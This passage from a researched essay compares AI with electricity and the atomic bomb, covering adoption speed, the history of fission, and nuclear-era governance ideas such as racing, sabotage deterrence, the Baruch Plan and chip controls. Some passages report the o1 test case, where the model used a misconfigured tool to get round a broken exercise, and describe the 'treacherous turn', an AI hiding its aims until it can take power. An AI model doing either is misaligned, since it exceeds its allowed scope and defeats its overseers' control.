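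Another difference is that AI may help with invention. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare three kinds of technology. A light bulb raises productivity growth while people are adopting it, but the effect fades once everyone has one. A dynamo has longer-lasting effects because it leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. A microscope also has longer-lasting effects, because it makes research more productive. Baily and colleagues find signs that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope, but they expect its integration into the economy to take a long time.

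AI Futures Project's main example is AI research. It argues that the usual obstacles to adoption hardly apply inside AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models cannot remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory, though they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

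Unlike the dynamo, AI could do the reorganising itself. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's other systems, draft new procedures and train the staff. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that general models had not removed the need to write large amounts of code by hand for each product. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens considers this already refuted, noting that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

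This would remove only the technical part of the delay. American engineers knew how to lay out an electric factory long before most owners built one. A plan still needs someone with the authority to move people and money, and someone to take the blame if it fails. AI would shorten this wait only if managers let it make such decisions, or if new firms built around AI drove the old ones out of business. The second is more likely, since new plants were also the first to electrify.

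oliviahelens also raises a point of logic. Slow adoption tells us about institutions, and a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. This is correct, since the size of a change and its speed are separate questions.

### Adoption and output in late 2026

AI has reached individuals far faster than electricity did. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. About a quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

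AI's share of working time is easier to compare with electric motors' share of factory horsepower than that quarter of firms is. Horsepower measures how much work the machines could do, but a firm counts as an AI user even if one employee occasionally asks a chatbot for help. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite put generative AI at 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024, a share it had reached in less than two years. Electric motors took about 15 years from their first use in a factory to reach a similar share of factory power, by the late 1890s, and about 25 years to reach 25%, in 1909. By this rough measure, AI is spreading several times faster than electricity did, though hours spent with a chatbot and horsepower are very different things.

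Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Profit is an imperfect measure, because competition can force companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. But productivity estimates are not much more encouraging. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large".

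Programming should be the best case for rapid change, since AI is very good at it and software firms have no factories to rebuild. MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, which is what a rise of 180% means. Coding then takes about 13% of the original time and everything else still takes 64%, so a release takes 77% of the original time and the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could produce only 56% more. Any further gain has to come from changing how people decide what to build, review it and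 test it.

The gap could also mean that some of the extra code is worth little. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) gives some evidence against this at one company. It followed 802 developers whose employer had told them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But a proposed change is still an early step towards a product that people use.

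These results fit David's account of electricity, applied to the early years of a general-purpose technology. We would also see them if AI were excellent at a few tasks but never did much for the economy, because the two kinds of technology look the same until work is reorganised. The figures are averages across firms, most of which have added AI to their existing routines, much as the first mill owners to use electricity attached a big electric motor to the old shafts. We could better judge the speed of the transition by measuring how much more firms produce when they have rebuilt their work around AI, and how quickly their rivals copy them.

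## The atomic bomb as a picture of sudden danger

People who compare AI to the atomic bomb expect a shock, rather than the decades of gradual change expected by those who compare it to electricity. In the story they have in mind, a few scientists foresee a weapon that their colleagues dismiss. The weapon arrives within a few years, and a handful of people can then do harm on a scale that used to be impossible, perhaps to the whole world. This is roughly what happened, but some details make the story less useful as a guide to AI.

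### From fission to Trinity

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933. According to Bernstein's *Leo Szilard* (1987), this was five years before anyone discovered fission and 12 years before the bomb. Szilard imagined an atom that would release two neutrons when one neutron hit it. Each could then hit another atom.

Suppose each atom that splits causes k others to split. Starting from one split, the nth round splits kⁿ atoms. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, the 80th round alone splits about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, 80 rounds take less than a millionth of a second.

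Szilard did not know which element would behave like this. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". According to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history of the episode, leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms Szilard was considering at the time.

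In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" As Szilard later told it, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that to Fermi this meant playing down the danger, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. People often disagree about AI in the same way.

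The table, based on Weart's list, shows how the main discoveries followed one another.

| Date | Discovery | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Neutrons can split uranium | Yes |
| March 1939 | Each split releases two or three new neutrons | Yes |
| March 1939 | The rare isotope uranium-235 is the kind that splits | Yes |
| Spring 1940 | Carbon can slow neutrons enough for a reactor to work | No |
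| Spring 1940 | A reactor can make plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb | No |
| Spring 1940 | People can separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, as they did for Hiroshima | No |

In 1939 Fermi, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and the French researchers in the field doubted that anyone would build a bomb for many years, if ever. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which needed tons of natural uranium. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, worked out that a bomb could use separated uranium-235 instead. The first self-sustaining chain reaction came in 1942. The United States exploded the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, and bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

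This is good evidence that the best-qualified people can be badly wrong about timing, because somebody may find a method they have not considered. It is weaker evidence that we should believe whoever is most alarmed, because we remember Szilard for being right and have mostly forgotten the scientists whose warnings did not come true.

### What Szilard's secrecy achieved

Szilard is an attractive model for people worried about AI because he seems to have foreseen a dangerous technology and acted in time. Katja Grace checked this story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilard's predictions were impressive, but the patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the army's attention. His later efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German bomb project somewhat, but this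 may have made little difference, since the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

The first attempt at secrecy almost worked. In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi each helped to show that fission releases neutrons, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to delay publication. British physicists promised their support, and so did a rival group in Washington. Only the French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie still had to agree. Weart lists several reasons why they refused:

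- Joliot-Curie believed in open science.
- The proposal seemed to come from two refugees with no standing, and the French doubted that everyone would keep to it.
- If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power.
- They had seen an American news report which wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already made their discovery.

They published in April 1939. Scientists in Britain and Germany read the paper and alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

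A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940. After France fell, the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks he had stopped the publication of sensitive results in the United States. Fermi had already agreed, angrily, to hold back his measurement showing that carbon hardly absorbs neutrons. German physicists also measured carbon, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. Grace is more doubtful, and they disagree about how close Germany ever was to a bomb.

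Historians also disagree about the effect of Szilard's most famous act, getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Physics World credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. But Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused American work to speed up later, and Weart calls the committee "all but inactive". Szilard's warning came almost six years before the Trinity test, but it did not prevent the bomb and, as far as we can tell, did little to hasten it.

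### The calculation about the atmosphere

The physicists who built the bomb also asked whether testing it might destroy the world. A bomb heats the air around it, and if nitrogen nuclei in the air collide hard enough, they fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the next layer of air enough to cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, worried about this for a time.

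Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against a bomb igniting the atmosphere in 1946. Hot air gains energy from fusion but also loses it, mostly as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. A fire can spread only if, at some temperature, fusion supplies energy faster than the air loses it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed that they fuse far more easily than seemed realistic, and still found that the losses were larger. By their figures, a bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, which would take on the order of a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive, compared with the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the Trinity bomb.

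They could not rule out that the air might burn in some way they had not thought of, and they recommended further work. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data notes that this paper came after the test, so the wartime reasoning may have been slightly different. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said in 1991 that physicists had known before Trinity that ignition was impossible. But Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the scientists were extrapolating further from what they knew. At Trinity, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. When the flash lasted longer than expected, the chemist James Conant thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. A 1979 study ruled out ignition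 of the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had a way to check whether it threatened the planet, although people sometimes say they gambled. They could compare two physical quantities, choosing every doubtful number to exaggerate the danger. Nobody has a similar calculation for AI, because nobody knows which two quantities to compare.

### How large the jump was

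AI Impacts has collected cases of abrupt technological progress to help judge whether AI might make such a jump, and the atomic bomb is one of the most extreme. AI Impacts compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of each. In 1940, no explosive had reached 2 kilograms. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 kilograms and the best of 1960 at 5 million.

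AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first of these jumps equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, which would mean that the power of explosives had been doubling about once every 600 years. The estimate assumes that past progress was exponential and relies on very few data points, but other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

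Measured by cost per unit of explosive power, there may have been no jump at all. In 2014 dollars, a Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding the cost of the factories, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price covers only the explosive and not the rest of the weapon. In 1945 a single aircraft became able to carry enough explosive power to destroy a city, but destruction does not seem to have become suddenly cheaper.

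The jump was so large because chemical explosives release the energy that binds atoms together, while nuclear ones release the far larger energy inside the nucleus, with no energy source in between. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Spending also contributed to the jump, since American funding rose enormously once a bomb looked possible. But AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the spending may have resulted from the jump, because a government that expects a jump has little reason to pay for small improvements.

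So the history of explosives gives no particular reason to expect AI to improve abruptly. Grace warns against concluding that AI will arrive suddenly from a vague memory that AI is like nuclear weapons and that nuclear weapons arrived suddenly.

### The extinction statement and the "Oppenheimer moment"

The comparison reached a mass audience in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the preamble, the organisers kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice such concerns.

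Taken literally, the sentence is a claim about priority, so someone could sign it while believing that AI would do its harm slowly, or in a way quite unlike a nuclear attack. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, comparing concern about AI to early discussions of atomic energy and quoting J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for conversations like those nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. But in 1939 and 1940 those conversations were largely about keeping results from Germany, and much of the public campaigning came after Hiroshima. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (November 1945) reported that 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT were appealing for international control and warning of an arms race.

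Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened two months after the statement. According to Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*, Nolan told an audience that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this" as their Oppenheimer moment. In an interview with Michigan Public (2023), he said the researchers were asking what a scientist owes the world when an invention may have unintended consequences.

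The phrase was still in use three years later, when TechRadar made Nolan's remark its quote of the day (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*). That September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and drew wide attention to alarm within the industry, as *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes. Within days the business commentator Scott Galloway asked whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell bombs to Procter & Gamble. For him, the scandal is that a few companies take the profits while the public bears the risk (*Oppenheimer, Inc*, 2026). *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) draws a different lesson, that scientists have real influence and therefore a moral responsibility to use it. Ball, by contrast, regards extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed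 on the public (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

Oppenheimer is an odd choice to illustrate a moment of decision, because he joined the project when it was already under way and his best-known doubts came after the bomb had worked. Researchers deciding whether to publish, or whether to build something at all, are in a position closer to that of Szilard and Fermi in 1939.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

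Physicists could calculate a good deal about the bomb before they had one. Frisch and Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need before anyone had separated more than a trace of it. AI developers mostly learn what a model can do after they have built it. They can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but not which abilities will come with the improvement. They find these by testing, and a test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

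Bomb designers could not always predict their results either. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected the test called Bravo to yield about 5 megatons, and it yielded 15. Their equations were correct, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. Such errors are more likely in AI than in a field with well-understood laws, because nobody can yet derive an AI system's behaviour from its design.

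Accidents aside, a bomb also goes off only when somebody decides to use it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares an American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, with the head of an AI company deciding to release a model. In both cases one person's decision could lead to millions of people being harmed. But a president chooses the harm, while in Gibbons's account the harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse a model, for example to develop biological weapons or attack power grids. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that civilian and military nuclear work are fairly easy to tell apart, since a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium. By contrast, the same AI system might help one user design a drug and another make a nerve agent.

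Gibbons's account leaves out harm that no user intends. AI agents sometimes take steps that nobody asked for. OpenAI reported an early example in 2024, when its model o1 was attempting a hacking exercise and the target computer failed to start. The model found a badly configured tool on the test network and used it to launch a new copy of the target that printed the answer. This caused no harm, and the model was still pursuing the goal its testers had set. But the nuclear comparison understates the difficulty of controlling AI in this respect, because a bomb cannot look for another way to reach its target when something blocks it.

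Hiroshima also settled the argument about whether the weapon worked. Within three months, scientists calling for international control could point to two ruined cities. AI has no equivalent, and Klyman and Piliero list "has not yet caused mass deaths" among its differences from nuclear weapons. They hope that governments will act without such a catastrophe. The Spectator suggests that AI's version of the Chernobyl nuclear accident might be a market crash in which trading systems built on the same data all sell at once. Nobody doubted what had destroyed Hiroshima, but people would argue for years about whether AI had caused such a crash.

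Even Hiroshima did not show that nuclear weapons could cause global harm. The bombs of 1945 destroyed cities. The fear of human extinction came later, with hydrogen bombs, arsenals of thousands of weapons and research on how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate.

### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

Research on nuclear winter is the basis of a different comparison. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight, cool the Earth and ruin harvests, even in countries that no bomb had hit. Lynas and Nordhaus (2025) point out in *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* that the worst consequences would come long after the explosions.

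In *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that the extinction statement encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. They see the danger of AI less as a nuclear strike than as damage that spreads between systems that depend on one another, in ways that are hard to predict. They believe this has already begun, with disinformation that breeds distrust, algorithms that deepen political divisions and fake media that weaken a shared sense of reality. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, similarly argues that AI can create risks across a whole society that come from neither a malfunction nor a malicious user.

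Their comparison captures the uncertainty well. Scientists have studied nuclear winter for more than forty years, and they still debate how small a war could cause one. In 2027, a United Nations panel will submit its findings on the effects of nuclear war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). But a nuclear winter has a sudden cause, a war that begins on a particular day, and governments can prevent the winter by preventing the war. The harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe have no such starting point, so their comparison gives less guidance about what to stop. It is also unclear how distrust and polarisation would grow into a catastrophe as large as a nuclear winter. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers a more complete account of slow harm, in which people lose influence as economies and governments no longer depend on their work.

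People who expect an abrupt loss of control reply with an argument that relies more on the physics of a chain reaction than on the history of the bomb. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has compared self-improving AI to a pile of uranium. Adding uranium has little effect until the pile reaches a critical mass, where each fission causes more than one further fission on average. The reaction then grows much faster than the people who built the pile can act. If AI systems reach the point where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, they too might escape human control after years in which nothing alarming had happened. On this view, today's disinformation is weak evidence about how large the eventual danger will be.

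Some add that the calm could be deceptive. An AI system that wanted power and understood its situation would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The reply shows that a lack of visible disaster is poor evidence of safety, but not that AI is near a critical point, or that there is one. By March 1939 the Columbia physicists could estimate that each fission released about two neutrons, close to the true figure of 2.5. The nearest equivalent for AI is the test described earlier, of whether automated research would speed itself up, but its result can change with every new model and every shortage of chips. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic fits the early stages of a runaway reaction, but it equally fits a large boost to research that later levels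 off.

The two sides also expect different kinds of warning. If Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack are right, the evidence will build up slowly in damaged institutions, and people will dispute how much of the damage AI caused. Yudkowsky's view implies that the first event everyone recognises as a demonstration may come too late to act on.

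## The atomic bomb as a model for competition and control

People can cite the atomic bomb to support opposite AI policies because nuclear history includes very different situations. In 1942 the United States was trying to build a bomb before Germany did. In 1946 it was the only country with one, and it offered to hand the technology to an international body. By the late 1960s the Americans and the Soviets could each destroy the other, and in 1968 they signed a treaty to keep most other countries from getting the bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence, and look for lessons in everything from the Manhattan Project to Cold War deterrence.

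The bomb, the uranium and the inspector have different counterparts in AI under each policy. Supporters don't always name all three, so the table includes some that they only imply.

| Policy for AI | Period it draws on | The bomb | The uranium | The inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to build it first | 1942–45 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Chips, electricity and skilled staff | None; each side relies on spies |
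| Deter rivals by threatening sabotage | The Cold War | Superintelligence | Data centres, which are also the targets | Intelligence agencies |
| Give an international body a monopoly | 1946 | The most dangerous AI systems | Computing power, which the body would control | The body's own staff |
| Inspect national and private projects | 1957 onwards | Dangerous systems built under cover of civilian work | Chips | An international agency |
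| Restrict exports | 1968 onwards | Advanced models in the wrong hands | Advanced chips | Export and customs officials |

### Racing to be first

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress on China, approved the report. They defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking, but also expected it to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with companies that build AI and data centres, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing, so that suppliers would fill those orders first.

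Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, pointed out in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the Manhattan Project had also worked through contracts with industry. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium reactors. But an army general was in charge, and the government owned the factories and the bombs. That ownership determined who could use the bomb in 1945. Kuiken said the commission had more or less left the arrangements for AI to the executive branch, so it is unclear who would own the AI.

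Axios also asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken answered that most people would rather the American government have it than the Chinese government. That would have been a good answer about the atomic bomb in 1942, because whoever owned a bomb could decide when to use it. It only partly answers the question about AI, because the owner might not be able to control what it had built.

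Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the comparison in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which began as part of the Manhattan Project. He called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to the laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. WUOT (2025), a local radio station, reported that Wright named China as the rival in place of Germany and warned that the United States would lose unless it freed its entrepreneurs and builders to act. Two Tennessee politicians and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, appeared with Wright, and all four talked about Oak Ridge's role in new nuclear energy, so the practical request was largely for electricity.

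That November, President Trump signed the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission uses AI to speed up research, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives its aim as doubling the productivity of American science. In this version of the analogy, AI is closer to the laboratory equipment, and nothing corresponds to the bomb. The comparison conveys only how hard the government intends to try.

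Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, but these officials don't mention that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts. German physicists and the armaments chief, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Manhattan Project only reached full speed after that decision. It wasn't needed to deter a German bomb, and its main effect was to make nuclear weapons arrive sooner.

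The Americans could not have known this, and it doesn't follow that China is holding back. Chinese companies compete hard to sell good AI models, but that is different from a crash programme to build AGI, and the United States would want to know which one it faces. Kuiken told the other commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. Anyone who followed that rule in 1942 would have raced to build the bomb regardless of what Germany was doing.

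### How long a lead lasts

Winning a race is only useful if the winner can use the lead. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years after the Trinity test. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, built with help from spies who had passed on the American design.

In 2022, the philosopher Toby Ord drew a lesson for AI from this failure of secrecy. Some people propose leaving much of the work on AI safety until just before anyone builds very powerful AI, when researchers will better understand what they are dealing with. According to Hatz's summary of the study, Ord replies that key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and rivals would stay close behind. If the leader needs a year to make a system safe and the nearest rival is eight months behind, the rival catches up four months before the leader finishes. The leader then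 has to choose between releasing an unsafe system and losing the race.

This is a single case, and the Soviet Union had unusually good spies in a country that was its wartime ally. But thieves could gain more from an AI project than the Soviets did from Los Alamos. A country that had the bomb's design still needed plutonium and the factories to make it, while a stolen copy of a trained model is a finished product that needs only computers to run. Companies also give some models away. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. In late 2026, the best Chinese ones trailed the American leaders by months rather than years.

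Secrecy can do harm even when it works. In a 2021 study that Hatz also reviews, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that it can badly damage both the trust that rivals need to cooperate and an organisation's ability to think through its decisions. Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races by combining an arms race with a patent race. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and safety research can even increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

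### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect rivals to attack it. They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which a superpower that attacked first would still face destruction in return.

The argument assumes that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, so states would rather sabotage a rival's project than let it finish. Large data centres are hard to hide and depend on external electricity supplies, so each state knows that its own project would be vulnerable to sabotage, and none openly tries to gain sole control of superintelligence.

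MAIM has the advantage of not requiring rivals to sign a treaty or trust one another, but it demands much more of the state making the threat than MAD does. A country hit by nuclear missiles knows that it has to respond, whereas a country that wants to stop a rival's superintelligence project has to find it, recognise that it is close to success, be able to disable it, and be willing to risk a war. If the country had an independent 80% chance of managing each of these, it would manage all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and an ambitious rival might accept those odds.

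Under MAD, a government that isn't sure whether an attack is coming can wait, because its submarines would survive a first strike and could still retaliate. But a government that waits too long under MAIM loses its chance to act, so it has a reason to strike while still in doubt.

Baum and colleagues instead propose that states deter attacks on their essential AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate, which would let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Hatz describes this proposal alongside MAIM. If these threats worked, they would prevent the sabotage that MAIM depends on. MAIM treats a data centre like a weapon that threatens other countries, while Baum and colleagues treat it like a city that its owner must protect. Both proposals follow Cold War reasoning, but the history of the Cold War gives no way to choose between them.

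### Offering to give it up

For a few years after 1944, powerful people seriously discussed giving up national control of nuclear technology. Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt. In 1946 an American committee produced a detailed scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations. Under the scheme, countries would surrender the technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a rare moment, when the bomb's spectacular effect and a general sense of crisis made people willing to consider proposals that would normally have sounded naive.

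An AI version would give an international organisation a monopoly over computing power instead of uranium. Its own staff would do the dangerous work, so it would have much less need to inspect work done elsewhere. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea, though according to Hatz they admit how much sovereignty countries would lose.

Zaidi and Dafoe blame the Baruch Plan's failure on the beginnings of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for this view, since the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb programme and admit inspectors, while the United States would have given up its bombs only after the new controls were working. American scientists would still have known how to build more. The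 Chinese government would see a plan that froze today's distribution of chips in much the same way.

Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this failure with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* says the two formed a "tacit partnership" during the 1960s. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, but only China and, almost certainly, Israel had them by then. The treaty was not the only reason, because American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb of their own. Still, the treaty is good evidence that bitter enemies can cooperate against a shared danger. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the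 same will happen with AI until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

The Baruch Plan would also be hard to copy for AI because private companies own most of the advanced systems. The American government owned every atomic bomb in 1946, so it could offer to give them up. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

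### Inspectors and chips

Many people who want international control prefer something milder, modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, have both proposed this. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) report in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also cited the agency as a guide when an interviewer asked about ending up like Oppenheimer.

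Nuclear inspectors, much like auditors, keep accounts of uranium and plutonium and check that none has disappeared from civilian use. The clear line between civilian and military nuclear work makes their job easier. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero explain that these countries receive nuclear fuel and promise not to enrich uranium. An inspector at a data centre would find no such line between civilian and military work.

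Chips are nevertheless the best counterpart to uranium suggested so far. Unlike algorithms, they can be counted and stopped at a border. Very few companies make the most advanced ones. Nvidia dominates their design, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Sastry and colleagues, who studied chip controls in detail, borrow the reasoning behind uranium controls without claiming that chips and uranium are alike. According to Hatz's summary, one limit they note is that publishing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent, and controls on chips come too late once a model is published.

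Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison fails because AI has no input that governments can keep from others for long. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get without them. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long doubted such reports but told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believes smuggling occurs, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Export controls also give Chinese firms a strong reason to develop their own chips.

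Better algorithms weaken the controls further. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 30,000 advanced chips working for 100 days, and that every year researchers halve the computing required. Five years later, training the same model in the same time would take fewer than 1,000 chips. Inspectors who could once look for a few enormous buildings would then have to check thousands of ordinary ones. Bomb designers also learned to use less material than the Hiroshima bomb did, but a chain reaction requires a minimum amount.

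The example also shows that chip controls work best on the newest and largest models, and only for a while. Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up, and say that the question is how to use it. A government might spend a few years preparing its defences against a dangerous capability before everyone has it. That would be worthwhile, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved much more.

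Inspectors also need permission to look. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, to find out whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or underground explosions. The Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and that August they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from far away. Both continued testing underground.

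An agreement of that kind on AI would cover what countries can observe from outside, such as the size of a data centre and its power supply, but not what the chips inside are doing. Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear treaties, is more hopeful. According to Hatz, Baker thinks countries could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled, provided they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

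### Whether the comparison has to be close

Hatz collected these studies to find out how researchers use nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that mentioned AI together with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then followed up their references. Hatz kept the 43 works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, drew explicitly on nuclear history and made recommendations.

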